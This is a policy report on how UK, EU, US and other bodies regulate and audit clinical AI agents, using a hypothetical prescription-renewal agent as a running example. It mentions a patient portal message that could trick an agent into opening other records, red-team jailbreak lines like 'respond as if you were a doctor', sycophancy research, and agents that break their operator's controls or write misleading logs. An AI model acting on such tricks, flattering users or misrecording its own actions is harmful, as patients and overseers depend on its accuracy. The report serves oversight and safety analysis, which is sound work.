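British device law is based on European directives from the 1990s and regulates software less strictly than the EU's current rules do. Makers can place many AI products in Class I, the lowest risk class, and register them without an independent assessment. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an advisory body the MHRA set up in 2025, wants to change this. In its report of 10 September 2026, the commission warned that regulators know little about the risks and benefits of such products, and that some may need more than self-registration, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

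The commission's main proposal is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A new product would start under close supervision, in hospitals that could show they were ready for it, and would gain fuller authorisation as evidence accumulated. The MHRA would monitor AI devices throughout their use and could fine makers that broke the law. Makers could also agree future changes with the regulator, much as they can under the American change control plans.

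The commission heard from more than 12,000 people. Of those who answered its call for evidence, 73% disagreed that the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance. People who answer such calls tend to have strong views, so these figures do not measure public opinion. The commission also used representative Ipsos polling and workshops with 78 members of the public, who put accuracy first and saw human oversight as a critical requirement.

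Commissioners discussed agents separately. According to Patient Safety Learning, citing the *Health Service Journal*, they considered a paper proposing tiers of regulation based on how autonomously an agent acts. They advised that agents, like human professionals, should prove themselves on simpler work before taking on riskier tasks. For the renewal agent, that might mean starting with drugs that need no blood tests. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026) show that, at an earlier meeting, members discussed accrediting "AI ready" hospitals, which could then use new systems sooner.

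These are sensible ideas, but the commission can only advise. When it reported, the government promised a formal response. The MHRA's announcement does not mention the AI Security Institute, although testing an agent before each promotion is close to work the institute already does. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, which did research for the commission, said the real test was whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

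### Two sets of rules in the European Union

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for decision support. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, so a notified body must assess it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause serious harm, the class is higher.

Under the AI Act, an AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is "high-risk" if device law requires a notified body to assess it. The vendor then has to manage risks, control the quality of its data, design the system for human oversight and make it record events automatically. One assessment can cover both laws, and the vendor can combine the paperwork.

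Hospitals must also monitor how a high-risk system works, keep the logs they control for at least six months, and assign competent people to oversee the system. The log requirement would create a legal duty to keep part of the renewal agent's log.

None of these high-risk duties applies to medical devices yet. They were due on 2 August 2027, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them until 2 August 2028. The date is earlier, 2 December 2027, for high-risk uses that the act lists separately, including emergency patient triage. The Commission has also proposed that the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to medical devices and that device law set the AI requirements instead. For now, a European vendor mainly has to satisfy the Medical Device Regulation.

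### The renewal agent in three jurisdictions

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a program which uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device in respect of that function. Part of the renewal agent is much like that program. Britain's rules derive from the directive that the court was interpreting, so the agent would probably be a medical device there too.

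| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the agent a device? | Unclear; the draft for the physician may be exempt | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Who checks it before sale? | Nobody, if exempt; otherwise usually the FDA | Possibly only the vendor, if Class I | A notified body |
| Who must report the patient's abnormal heart rhythm under device law? | Nobody, if exempt; otherwise the hospital tells the vendor, which tells the FDA | The vendor tells the MHRA | The vendor tells the national authority |

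The American answer depends heavily on the physician. The vendor must intend for her to be able to check the basis for each draft, but the exemption does not require that she have time to do so. If she approves drafts she has barely read, the vendor can still point to the explanatory note. *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, describes the danger of a person staying nominally responsible for a decision that the system has in practice already made.

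If the hospital lets the agent renew some drugs without approval, the agent is no longer making a recommendation to a professional, so the American exemption should not apply. If the vendor supplied an automatic-approval setting, the FDA could treat that setting as evidence of what the vendor intended. If the hospital's own IT staff built a way around the approval step, the agency would have a much weaker case against the vendor. Under EU law, a hospital that changes a device's intended purpose can take on the manufacturer's obligations.

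### What device law leaves out

**Transcription tools.** Many hospitals use "ambient" software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. HTN reports that the MHRA has confirmed that some products intended solely to transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. The FDA has treated some documentation software as administrative support, but it is unclear which products qualify. Mistakes in notes can affect other software that relies on them. For example, if a transcription tool leaves spironolactone out of the cardiologist's notes and nobody corrects them, the renewal agent may never receive that information.

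England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) can also examine these tools. It investigates risks to patients, whether or not the software involved is a medical device, and has legal powers to enter premises and demand information. It has opened an investigation into the tools' use in hospitals, according to HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026).

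**Scheduling and billing agents.** American law excludes software for administrative support from the definition of a medical device, and most scheduling and billing software has no medical purpose under European or British law either. This makes sense for an agent that moves a dental appointment, but an agent that gives a patient with palpitations a slot in three weeks has, in effect, triaged that patient. Vendors have a reason to keep their products administrative. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who advises the industry, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig".

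A physician can ask a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude whether lisinopril and spironolactone are safe together. Because the developer sells the chatbot for general use, it falls outside the FDA's current oversight, and usually outside device regulation in Britain and the EU for the same reason. The physician still answers to her employer and licensing board, and HIPAA may limit what she can type. But no device regulator will have tested the answer, and the hospital may have no record that she asked.

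The FDA wants vendors to test the finished product, "not the foundation model standing alone". It has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency, including known failures in healthcare, the source of training data and commitments to give notice of updates. Vendors could refer to this file in their own applications with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any use, and the agency acknowledges that developers have "limited incentive to disclose". If an update made a popular model more likely to omit drug warnings, the FDA would have to pursue the fault through each vendor whose product counts as a device, and could miss agents that do not count as devices.

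## What can HIPAA enforcers examine in an AI agent?

The Office for Civil Rights in the US health department, which enforces HIPAA, can demand the renewal agent's log from a hospital, whether or not the agent is a medical device. Its powers also cover vendors and model developers that handle patient data for the hospital. But it can only check how these organisations handled the data. If the agent reads the right records and then renews a dangerous dose, the hospital has probably broken no HIPAA rule.

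### Three rules and the organisations they bind

Congress passed the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) in 1996, and the health department wrote the detailed rules. The Privacy Rule governs "protected health information", meaning health data that identify a person and are held by an organisation subject to HIPAA or by its contractor. A hospital can use this information without the patient's permission to treat her, get paid and run its own operations. Most other uses need her written authorisation or a specific exception.

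The Security Rule requires organisations to keep patients' electronic information confidential, available to those who need it, and safe from unauthorised changes. Under the Breach Notification Rule, an organisation that exposes patients' information must tell them within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must also tell the health department, by the same deadline if the breach affects 500 or more people and in a yearly batch if it affects fewer.

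These rules bind insurers, nearly all hospitals and doctors, and the clearing houses that process their claims. They also bind "business associates", the contractors that handle protected health information for them. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018) includes contractors that do data analysis, quality assurance or patient safety work. A vendor whose agent reads records for a hospital is a business associate, and so is the base model's developer if the vendor sends it patient data to process. If the hospital runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer never receives the data, so HIPAA does not bind the developer.

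### How the office investigates

Most cases start with a complaint, which anyone can file, or with an organisation's own breach report. In practice, the office investigates every reported breach that affects 500 people or more. It can also open a review on its own initiative, and the HITECH Act of 2009 requires it to do periodic audits.

Hospitals and business associates must cooperate with investigations by the Office for Civil Rights and give it access to their premises and relevant records during business hours. The office can also issue subpoenas. CAISI has no comparable powers. A model developer that has refused to sign an agreement with CAISI would still have to answer the office's questions about patient data it processed for a hospital's vendor.

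The office closes most cases with advice or voluntary corrections. In more serious cases, it usually negotiates a settlement that requires the organisation to pay a sum and follow a supervised corrective plan. It can also impose fines. Other hospitals may learn little from the outcome because the published agreements tend to give little detail. Fisher (2026) complained in *Ransomware Fallout* that the office's October settlement with Lehigh Valley Health Network contained only the bare minimum of facts.

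### Applying the rules to the renewal agent

Before the hospital switches the agent on, it has to analyse the risks to its electronic records. It should check whether a patient could write a portal message that tricks the agent into opening other people's records, and whether the model's developer keeps the text it receives. The analysis does not have to cover whether the agent gives good medical advice.

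The hospital also needs a business associate contract with the vendor, which needs one with the developer. These contracts must limit what the contractor does with the data, and must require it to report breaches and let the health department see its relevant records. A developer could not train its next model on the patient's messages unless the contract allowed it. HIPAA does not require a clause on model updates or known clinical failures, so the hospital or vendor would have to negotiate those terms itself.

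Enforcers can also examine which health information an agent can access. The Privacy Rule requires hospitals to limit most uses of health information to the "minimum necessary". eCFR's *§ 164.514 Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures*, part of the government's online text of federal regulations, requires a hospital to identify which members of its workforce need which kinds of information. The hospital may not use a whole medical record unless it can specifically justify doing so. The rule was written with human staff in mind, but the hospital still answers for what its software reads. A prescription renewal agent needs the medication list, allergies and recent blood results, but probably not notes from a knee operation in 2009.

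A hospital can also restrict an agent's access too much. In one version of the lisinopril case, the agent missed the second drug because it had no access to the cardiology clinic's medication list. A privacy officer might have approved that setting as a sensible restriction. HIPAA did not require it, because an agent that checks for drug interactions needs the patient's full medication list. But an investigator looking for excessive access would have no reason to object.

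The Security Rule is more explicit about software. eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* requires systems to admit only "persons or software programs" that have access rights. It also requires a unique name or number to identify and track each user, but leaves unclear whether an agent counts as one. A hospital would still be wise to give the agent its own account. If the agent signs in as the physician, the records could show her opening hundreds of charts overnight, with no way to separate her work from the software's.

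The same section requires "audit controls", which are ways to "record and examine activity" in systems that hold patient data, but it does not list the events a hospital must record. An ordinary access log might show that the agent's account opened the patient's medication list at 9:14. Such a log could well satisfy the rule without containing the drug-interaction warning, the model version or the draft that the physician approved. The office can demand any part of a fuller agent log that bears on compliance, but it may have no grounds to object if the hospital does not keep one.

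In January 2025, the department proposed a revision of the Security Rule that would tighten some of this. For example, hospitals would have to keep an inventory of the technology that handles patient data, and the proposal specifically mentions AI software. The office received nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The government has since moved the revision to its list of long-term actions. The target for final action changed from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026).

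The industry also objects to the proposal's wording. The EHR Association, a group of companies that make electronic record systems, pointed out in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" without naming a source. The July 2027 date is a projection, so hospitals buying agents now should base their plans on the existing rule.

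### A wrong record and a dangerous dose

Suppose the agent confuses the woman on lisinopril with another patient of the same name. It opens the other woman's record, finds a normal potassium result and drafts a 90-day renewal. Its message to the first patient mentions the second patient's HIV medication.

HIPAA applies because the hospital has disclosed one patient's information to another. The disclosure is presumed to be a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. Without that showing, the hospital would have to notify the patient whose information it disclosed. If she complained, the office could ask for the access log, the agent's permissions, the risk analysis and the vendor's contract. If the same matching fault had affected 600 patients, the office would open an investigation without waiting for a complaint.

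The case is less clear if the agent opens the wrong record but sends nothing out. The breach rule has an exception for people who look at information by mistake, in good faith and within their authority, as long as nobody then misuses it. It is uncertain whether that exception can cover software. The hospital might never notice the mistake, because an agent with permission to open every patient's record does not trigger an alert when it opens the wrong one.

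Now suppose the agent opens the right record using its own account, reads only what it needs and encrypts everything it sends. But it ignores the warning about spironolactone and drafts a 90-day lisinopril prescription without a blood test, and the physician approves it. The patient is hospitalised with an abnormal heart rhythm. She could complain to the Office for Civil Rights, but the office would find that every access was permitted. The Security Rule's duty to protect the integrity of records would not help her because it covers unauthorised changes, and the hospital authorised this one.

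HIPAA could still help her find out what happened. Patients have a right to see records that a provider uses, even in part, to make decisions about them, under eCFR's *§ 164.501 Definitions*. The agent's draft and its note to the physician seem to fit that description. The technical log fits less clearly, since a hospital might argue that it kept the log only to maintain the software.

A new Privacy Rule will cut the time hospitals have to answer such requests from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension (Pennic, 2026, *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*). The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), and providers have a further 180 days to comply.

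### Narrow audits and slow cases

A complaint or breach report can start an investigation only after someone notices a problem. Periodic audits are supposed to find problems earlier, but the office's record on them is poor.

The health department's inspector general found in HHS OIG's *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* (2024) that the Office for Civil Rights had met its legal duty to carry out audits but had assessed only 8 of the 180 requirements in the HIPAA rules. Two of the eight came from the Security Rule, and National Law Review identifies them as risk analysis and risk management, which are both administrative safeguards. The audits did not test technical safeguards, so a hospital with no working audit controls could have gone through an audit without a finding on that point.

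Foley & Lardner's *OCR Says HIPAA Audits Will Resume* reports that the Office for Civil Rights audited 166 providers, insurers and clearing houses and 41 business associates in 2016 and 2017. The office published the results in 2020. Fierce Healthcare's *OCR missed opportunities to prevent health information breaches* reports that the inspector general found the office had completed no audits since 2017, and that the office told Congress it had lacked the money to start any in 2022.

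In its reply to the inspector general, the office said it expected to resume audits around the end of 2024. It later announced a round covering 50 organisations and the parts of the Security Rule most relevant to hacking and ransomware. This focus is reasonable for a small office, but it gives a hospital little reason to expect questions about its renewal agent.

None of four recent cases from the office was about the conduct of an AI agent. Three were settlements that followed ransomware attacks. The health plans of Spencer Gifts, a retailer, settled in June (HHS, 2026), OSF Healthcare paid $552,250 in August (Jaeger, 2026), and Lehigh Valley settled in October. The fourth case, also in August, concerned a patient's right to see records. *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026) noted that the pace of settlements had slowed significantly over the previous year and a half.

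That does not mean agents are handling records well. The attack on Lehigh Valley happened in February 2023, more than three and a half years before the settlement. At that pace, a privacy failure by an agent in 2026 might not lead to a public settlement until 2030.

### Could an institute see patient records?

If CAISI wanted to study how the renewal agent behaves with real patients, HIPAA would give the hospital several lawful ways to share its data.

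| Route | What CAISSI could receive | What has to be in place | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified data | Records stripped of identifiers | Removal of a set list of identifiers, or an expert's finding that the risk is very small | May lose dates and other useful detail |
| Limited data set | Records without names, contact details or record numbers, but with dates | A data use agreement | Only for research, public health or health care operations |
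| Identifiable records for research | The records the study needs | Patients' authorisation, or a waiver from a review board | Slow to arrange |
| Business associate | What it needs to do a job for the hospital | A business associate contract | CAISSI works for the hospital and HIPAA binds it |
| Contractor to a health oversight agency | What that agency's inquiry needs | Written authority from the agency | Only matters within the agency's powers |

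CAISSI could get patient records more easily if it were itself a "health oversight agency". HIPAA allows a hospital to give such an agency identifiable records without the patients' authorisation or a business associate contract. To qualify, a public body must have legal authority to oversee health care, or a government programme that cannot check who qualifies or who is following its rules without health information. A body that enforces civil rights laws also counts if such information bears on its cases.

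An agency can meet the definition without being a health agency. The health department's commentary, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, names the Environmental Protection Agency as well as the FDA and the Office for Civil Rights. CAISSI's supporters might argue that an institute that tests AI for the whole economy should also count.

A lawyer for a cautious hospital would probably reject the argument, because the Environmental Protection Agency enforces standards and sometimes needs health data to do it, while CAISI enforces nothing and its mandate does not mention health care. The commentary also warns against turning the definition into a "catch-all category" that agencies could use to justify any request for information.

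*Permitted Uses and Disclosures*, a federal fact sheet, stresses that HIPAA permits disclosures to health oversight agencies but does not require them. Even the FDA can compel a device maker or hospital to disclose information only where another law gives it that power. If Congress named CAISSI a health oversight agency and did nothing else, a hospital could still refuse its request.

CAISSI has a better chance of getting records if it works for another agency. The definition of an oversight agency includes people and bodies acting under a contract with such an agency or under authority it grants. In one example from the fact sheet, contractors for the Medicare and Medicaid agency collect records directly from providers. A memorandum of understanding can serve as proof that a contractor is acting for the agency. The FDA could therefore ask CAISSI to help investigate a clinical agent, and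 a hospital could send the agent's logs directly to CAISSI's testers.

The contract has to be for oversight, however. According to the commentary, committees that helped the government decide on payment codes did not become oversight agencies just by having government contracts. CAISSI would also be limited to the FDA's authority, so this route would not work if the renewal agent was not a device. The Office for Civil Rights could bring CAISSI in to help with the wrong-record case, but not to judge the dose. A state medical board investigating the physician who approved the renewal is another possible partner, and the fact sheet treats such boards as oversight agencies.

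CAISSI could instead legally work for the hospital as a business associate, but the role would suit it poorly. Private accreditation bodies already receive records this way, and the rules let a business associate combine data from several hospitals to analyse their operations. However, a quality study counts as part of a hospital's operations only if its primary purpose is not to produce general knowledge, and CAISSI exists to produce such knowledge. CAISSI, a federal testing body, would also have to accept a hospital's contract terms and answer to the Office for Civil Rights for its own security.

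A limited data set for research looks best for most of CAISSI's work. HIPAA's definition of research includes "testing, and evaluation" meant to contribute to general knowledge, which fairly describes a study of how often renewal agents drop warnings. Congress has encouraged hospitals to use limited data sets where practical, as the Network for Public Health Law's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (2025) explains. CAISSI would have to promise to protect the data and not to identify or contact the patients.

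The main reason to prefer a limited data set to fully de-identified data is that it can keep real dates. Under the standard method of de-identification, a hospital removes every part of a date except the year. In the lisinopril case, a tester could not then tell whether the last potassium result came before or after the cardiologist added spironolactone three weeks ago, so they could not judge whether the agent was right to ask for a blood test. With an expert's approval, the hospital might instead shift all of a patient's dates by the same number of days, which preserves the order of events.

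Neither form is easy to produce from an agent log. Names turn up in patients' messages and doctors' notes, and a record of a tool call may include the patient's record number in a web address. The hospital has to find and remove all of these identifiers, but it can replace them with a code that only it can trace back to the patient. If CAISSI found that the agent had ignored a dangerous warning in case 417, the hospital could then identify and call that patient.

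An investigation of a single injury is simpler because the patient can sign an authorisation for the hospital to give her records to CAISSI, whatever CAISSI's oversight status. If the hospital refuses, she could request the records herself and pass them on, although she might not get the technical log. Other laws, such as the stricter federal rules on addiction treatment records, may add conditions to any of these routes.

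### Health chatbots outside HIPAA

Many people will ask a general chatbot about their medication instead of the hospital's agent. If the woman on lisinopril pastes her medication list into a general chatbot, HIPAA usually does not protect the list, because the company is serving her, not a hospital or insurer. The same company could be a business associate when it sells the same model to her hospital.

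The new Privacy Rule will probably increase the amount of data that leaves HIPAA's protection. According to Pennic, the rule defines a "personal health application" as an app that serves the consumer and is not managed by an organization bound by HIPAA, and it makes electronic transfers of records to these apps free. This helps patients who want their records in one place, but the Office for Civil Rights has no authority over what an app does with the records once it receives them.

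The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against companies whose practices are unfair or deceptive, and it can demand documents and testimony while it investigates. It also enforces the Health Breach Notification Rule, which covers many health apps that HIPAA does not. Under that rule, sharing data without the user's permission can count as a breach even if no hacker was involved. In its first case under the rule, in 2023, the FTC accused the prescription discount company GoodRx of passing users' health information to advertisers. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million.

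A chatbot that pulls in a patient's hospital records and readings from her watch probably falls under the breach rule. One that only answers typed questions may not, but the company still has to keep its privacy promises.

The FTC's powers over bad medical advice are weaker. It does not approve chatbots before release, and one wrong answer about potassium would not obviously be an unfair or deceptive practice. The agency would have a better case if the company had advertised, without evidence, that its chatbot was as accurate as a doctor. Texas used its own consumer protection law this way in 2024, when its attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over accuracy claims for software that summarised hospital patients' records. The FTC could bring a similar case against the renewal agent's vendor, but generally not against a non-profit hospital, because the agency's main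 statute applies to businesses run for profit.

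## What have the institutes done in healthcare so far?

Most of the institutes' work on healthcare is guidance or general research. Japan's institute has gone furthest, with a guide of about 100 pages for companies that build health products on language models. CAISI has asked healthcare organisations what stops them from adopting agents, and UK AISI has measured how many people use AI for emotional support.

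### Japan's guide for healthcare companies

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in the Healthcare Sector* came out on 3 April 2026. A sub-working group of the institute wrote it with the Japan Digital Health Alliance, an industry body. Ubie leads the group. It sells a consumer health app and a tool that drafts discharge summaries and referral letters for hospitals. The other members include the mental health app Awarefy, the research contractor CMIC, the food company Ajinomoto, and SherLOCK, which tests AI products for safety and security.

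The guide is for "AI providers", businesses that build products on a language model trained by someone else. For the renewal agent, that would be the vendor. The guide covers only software that generates text. It excludes medical devices because Japanese law already requires approval or certification for them. That leaves note-writing tools, literature searches, health chatbots, mental health apps and medication reminders. American and British device regulators leave many of the same products alone, so the group chose to work on a real gap in regulation.

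The guide does not cover the renewal agent, for two reasons. It classes software that supports treatment decisions as a medical device, which is outside its scope. It also leaves agents that use outside tools to later revisions, on the grounds that they carry different risks and may need new criteria.

The guide applies ten "evaluation perspectives", which the institute had already published for AI in general, to health products. They are harmful output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk and unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness, data quality and verifiability. The guide divides a product's life into five phases: design, choice of model, implementation, verification, and operation after release. It gives one example check for each perspective in each phase, 50 in all. The checks apply to the whole product, including its databases, screens and terms of use.

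One check on high-risk use takes place in the verification phase. Medical experts and "red teams", who try to make the product misbehave, ask it for a firm diagnosis, report urgent symptoms and ask questions outside its purpose. The product should refuse or refer the person to a human, even when a tester tries to get round its safeguards with a line like "respond as if you were a doctor".

One robustness check in the implementation phase covers bad input. The product should standardise different ways of writing the same thing, filter out noise and handle unexpected input. If essential information is missing or contradictory, it should ask for more or report that it cannot continue, rather than force a conclusion. The renewal agent did roughly this when it found no recent potassium result and asked for a blood test.

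The verifiability check for the same phase comes closest to what an auditor needs. The company should keep a searchable record of every input and output, with the reference material behind it, the time and the session. It should also record the versions of the model and the reference data, along with the model's settings and standing instructions. It should keep a history of who created, changed and approved each text, and protect against tampering.

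A hospital could satisfy HIPAA's rule on audit controls with much less than that. But the check was written for text generators and does not mention tool calls. In the version of the lisinopril case where the interaction checker timed out, a log that met this standard might include the faulty draft and the physician's approval but not the failed call.

The guide also cites a class action as a reason for keeping good records. Patients sued Sharp HealthCare, an American provider that used the AI tool Abridge to record consultations and draft notes. Abridge's records indicated that patients had been told about the recording and had agreed to it. The patients say neither happened. If they are right, even a complete log would have misled an auditor, because the software being audited wrote the entry.

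For products already in use, the guide recommends rerunning the original test set on a regular schedule, with an alert when scores fall below a threshold. It also recommends repeating the whole verification phase before moving to a new version of the base model. The guide sorts incidents into four levels of severity. Dangerous medical advice to a patient is "critical", and the company should respond at once and consider suspending the service. The steps for handling an incident do not include reporting it to the institute or to a regulator, so a company could follow all of them without the institute learning of the incident.

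### How much weight the guide can bear

Companies do not have to follow the guide, and the institute has not audited any product against it. They fill in the checklist themselves and decide how many false statements or harmful answers are acceptable. According to the guide, nobody has yet settled how much safety is enough in healthcare. The group also plans interviews and pilot projects to find out whether developers will find the guide usable.

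It could still help an auditor, because it comes close to supplying criteria for auditing text products in healthcare. A hospital could already copy the verifiability check into a vendor contract and ask an outside firm to test the product against it.

Industry authors contributed knowledge that a government office might have lacked. Ubie describes spending several months with each hospital client when it installs its product, explaining how AI behaves and adjusting how staff use it. Awarefy reports a problem with recommending that users see a professional, one of the most common safeguards in health chatbots. Some users answer, "Please don't tell me to talk to a specialist", or explain that they are asking the AI because they cannot get help anywhere else. A product that passes the guide's check on referral can still leave these users without help.

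The group also has a clear conflict of interest, because the companies in it sell the kinds of products that the guide covers. Three of them describe their own work in the guide's closing chapter. The institute does not present these articles as findings, but a hurried buyer could take them for an endorsement. The group's published member list includes no hospitals, patients' groups or health regulators.

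SherLOCK argues in its article that a vendor's assessment of its own product is insufficient in a field like healthcare, and that independent testing works better. SherLOCK has an interest in this conclusion because it offers such testing, but it is probably right. Under the guide's less strict checklist, a company need only consider third-party evaluation "as appropriate", and can use an internal audit to prove that its logs work.

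It is hard to know how much of this softness comes from the companies. The Japanese government's AI guidelines for business also rely on voluntary action, and the guide openly follows them. The guide states that its main concern about future rules is to keep excessive regulation from stifling innovation. Anyone who wanted to turn the checklist into binding criteria should first bring in hospitals and patients to revise it.

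### CAISSI's listening sessions and agent standards

CAISSI, then still called CAISI, started two related projects on 17 February 2026, the larger of which is the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it has three parts: helping industry to develop agent standards and the United States to lead in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agent security and identity. The announcement gives coding, email, calendars and shopping as examples of what agents do, but does not mention clinical work.

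The second project includes healthcare. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* invited organisations in healthcare, finance and education to online workshops in April. Applicants had until the end of March to send one page on what was holding back their use of AI for one or more common tasks. CAISI wanted examples of both failure and success, particularly from people who buy, evaluate and install these systems.

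Because the question was about barriers to adoption, a hospital's well-founded doubts about an agent could be listed as obstacles to remove. Still, a hospital that had switched off a renewal agent because it kept losing drug warnings would have been an ideal participant. If any such hospital took part, CAISSI now has first-hand evidence of how clinical agents fail.

Stevie Bergman, the institute's head of applied systems, talked about the project at a conference in May. According to GovCIO Media's *As Agentic AI Emerges, NIST Rethinks How Standards Keep Up*, Bergman said organisations that adopt AI need to be able to work out "which should I adopt, which is best for my use cases". NIST could help experts in each field through pilots and evaluations, then publish papers and guidelines on what it learned. A pilot with a hospital would take CAISI further into clinical practice than anything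 it has done so far. CAISI does not appear to have announced one, or to have published any findings from the healthcare sessions.

Other speakers gave reasons to expect slow progress. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group that works with NIST, said that developers probably know how to measure their systems reasonably well compared with many of the organisations that use them. Hospitals also still use plenty of older, predictive AI, and Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards policy, said that the standards community had barely begun to work out how to evaluate it.

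On its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page, NIST promises to meet with industry and study where standards are missing. The most visible work since February has been on identity, meaning how a computer system can tell which agent is acting, for whom and with what permission. Bill Fisher of NIST argued for this work in an August post (Fisher, 2026, *Back to the Future*), and a second post in October gave principles for designing systems that manage agent identity (Booth, 2026, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*).

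This is general cybersecurity work, but hospitals need it. A NIST standard would give a hospital a recognized way to set up the renewal agent's own account, though it could not settle whether an agent counts as a user under HIPAA.

In October, NIST and two security agencies also published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent breaks its operator's controls without being told to (gHale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). A prescription-renewal agent that skipped the physician's approval could fit that definition, but one that followed every rule and missed a drug interaction would not.

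The American Medical Association released its own framework for governing healthcare agents in October, one of several efforts by industry groups to provide guidance in the absence of federal regulation (Vaidya, 2026, *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*).

### British research on people who use chatbots

UK AISI's blog lists its work back to February 2024, and none of the titles is about healthcare. The closest subject is how people relate to chatbots. *One in three using AI for emotional support and conversation, UK says* (Vallance, 2025), a BBC article, reports the institute's finding that one in three UK adults uses AI for emotional support or social interaction, and one in 25 does so every day. The figures appeared in the institute's first report on trends in frontier AI, which also drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models.

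One in 25 adults is roughly two million people, so even a rare kind of harm would affect many of them. But the figures count emotional support and ordinary conversation together, and they measure how common this use is but not whether it helps or hurts anyone. A health regulator could use them to argue that chatbots deserve attention, but would need a different study to decide what to do.

Some of the institute's general research would also apply in clinics. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the phrasing of a user's message affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it tells people what they want to hear. A patient who writes "these two are fine together, aren't they?" might therefore get a less reliable answer than one who writes "are these two fine together?" In June the institute released RealityTest, which checks whether AI systems admit to being AI when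 asked, in text and speech and in five languages. A patient who asks the renewal agent whether she is talking to a nurse should get a truthful answer, and a hospital could test for that before it starts using the agent.

Research on advice comes closer to medicine. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that after 20-minute conversations with an AI, people reported following its advice on topics such as health, careers and relationships. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of what happens when models adapt to individual users over time, describes this result and a contrasting one. When Landes and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the reasons an AI gave for moral advice, few people adopted the badly justified advice.

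Neither experiment establishes how patients would respond to an agent's advice. People may say they followed advice when they did not, and deciding whether to take a tablet is different from answering a moral question. If patients respond to good reasons, a renewal agent that explains why a blood test is needed will probably persuade more of them to have one. The same skill would make a wrong message more dangerous, because a language model can write a persuasive explanation for a mistake.

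The most direct evidence on medical advice came from the University of Oxford. Its *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the largest study yet of the public using language models for medical decisions, conducted with MLCommons and other institutions and published in *Nature Medicine*. CADE's *Oxford study warns against relying on AI chatbots for health advice* reports that the study was a controlled experiment with 1,300 people in the UK and models including ChatGPT, Llama 3 and one from Cohere.

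The chatbots tended to give inaccurate and inconsistent information, even though such models do well in medical exams. Part of the problem was how people interpreted the answers and acted on them. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and today's models would probably make fewer factual errors, but a worried person may still fail to describe the right symptoms or misunderstand the reply.

UK AISI has the skills to run a study like this one. It already does experiments with large numbers of people and would not need a hospital's permission. But ministers have given it other priorities.

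### Singapore's pilots and the network's joint tests

Singapore has come closest to testing AI that a hospital uses. In its Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, organisations with generative AI applications, including at least one public hospital, worked with private firms that specialise in testing. The AI Verify Foundation, which the government's media and technology regulator set up, ran the pilot. The country's AI safety institute is a separate body based at a university, so the pilot was not an institute review, but it is a useful precedent for hospitals willing to let outsiders test their AI.

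In July 2025 the international network reported on a joint exercise in which its members tested agents to improve testing methods. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. None of these subjects is medical, but leaks are relevant to hospitals because an agent that reveals one customer's details to another could do the same with patients. The network's members could adapt the exercise by giving the agent invented health records.

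Smaller groups of institutes have tested models together. The American and British institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. In July 2026 they published a preliminary assessment of the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. A hospital whose vendor uses one of these models in its agent could learn something about the underlying model from such a test, but little about how the model handles a medication list.

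After the San Diego meeting, the network also published a list of good practices and open questions for automated evaluations, which NIST described as a preliminary consensus. The list concerns AI in general, but anyone who tests a clinical agent could use it.

### Guidance, research, tests and reviews

| Type of work | What the institutes have done | How much of it is medical |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Japan's healthcare guide | All of it, but it leaves out medical devices and agents |
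| Guidance | NIST's work on agent identity and incidents; the network's practices for automated evaluations | None specifically |
| Research | CAISSI's listening sessions | One of three sectors; no findings published |
| Research | UK AISI's work on emotional support, sycophancy and whether AI admits to being AI | Emotional support overlaps with mental health |
| Model and agent tests | Joint American and British model tests; the network's joint test of agents | No medical subject named |
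| Reviews of clinical systems in use | None | None |

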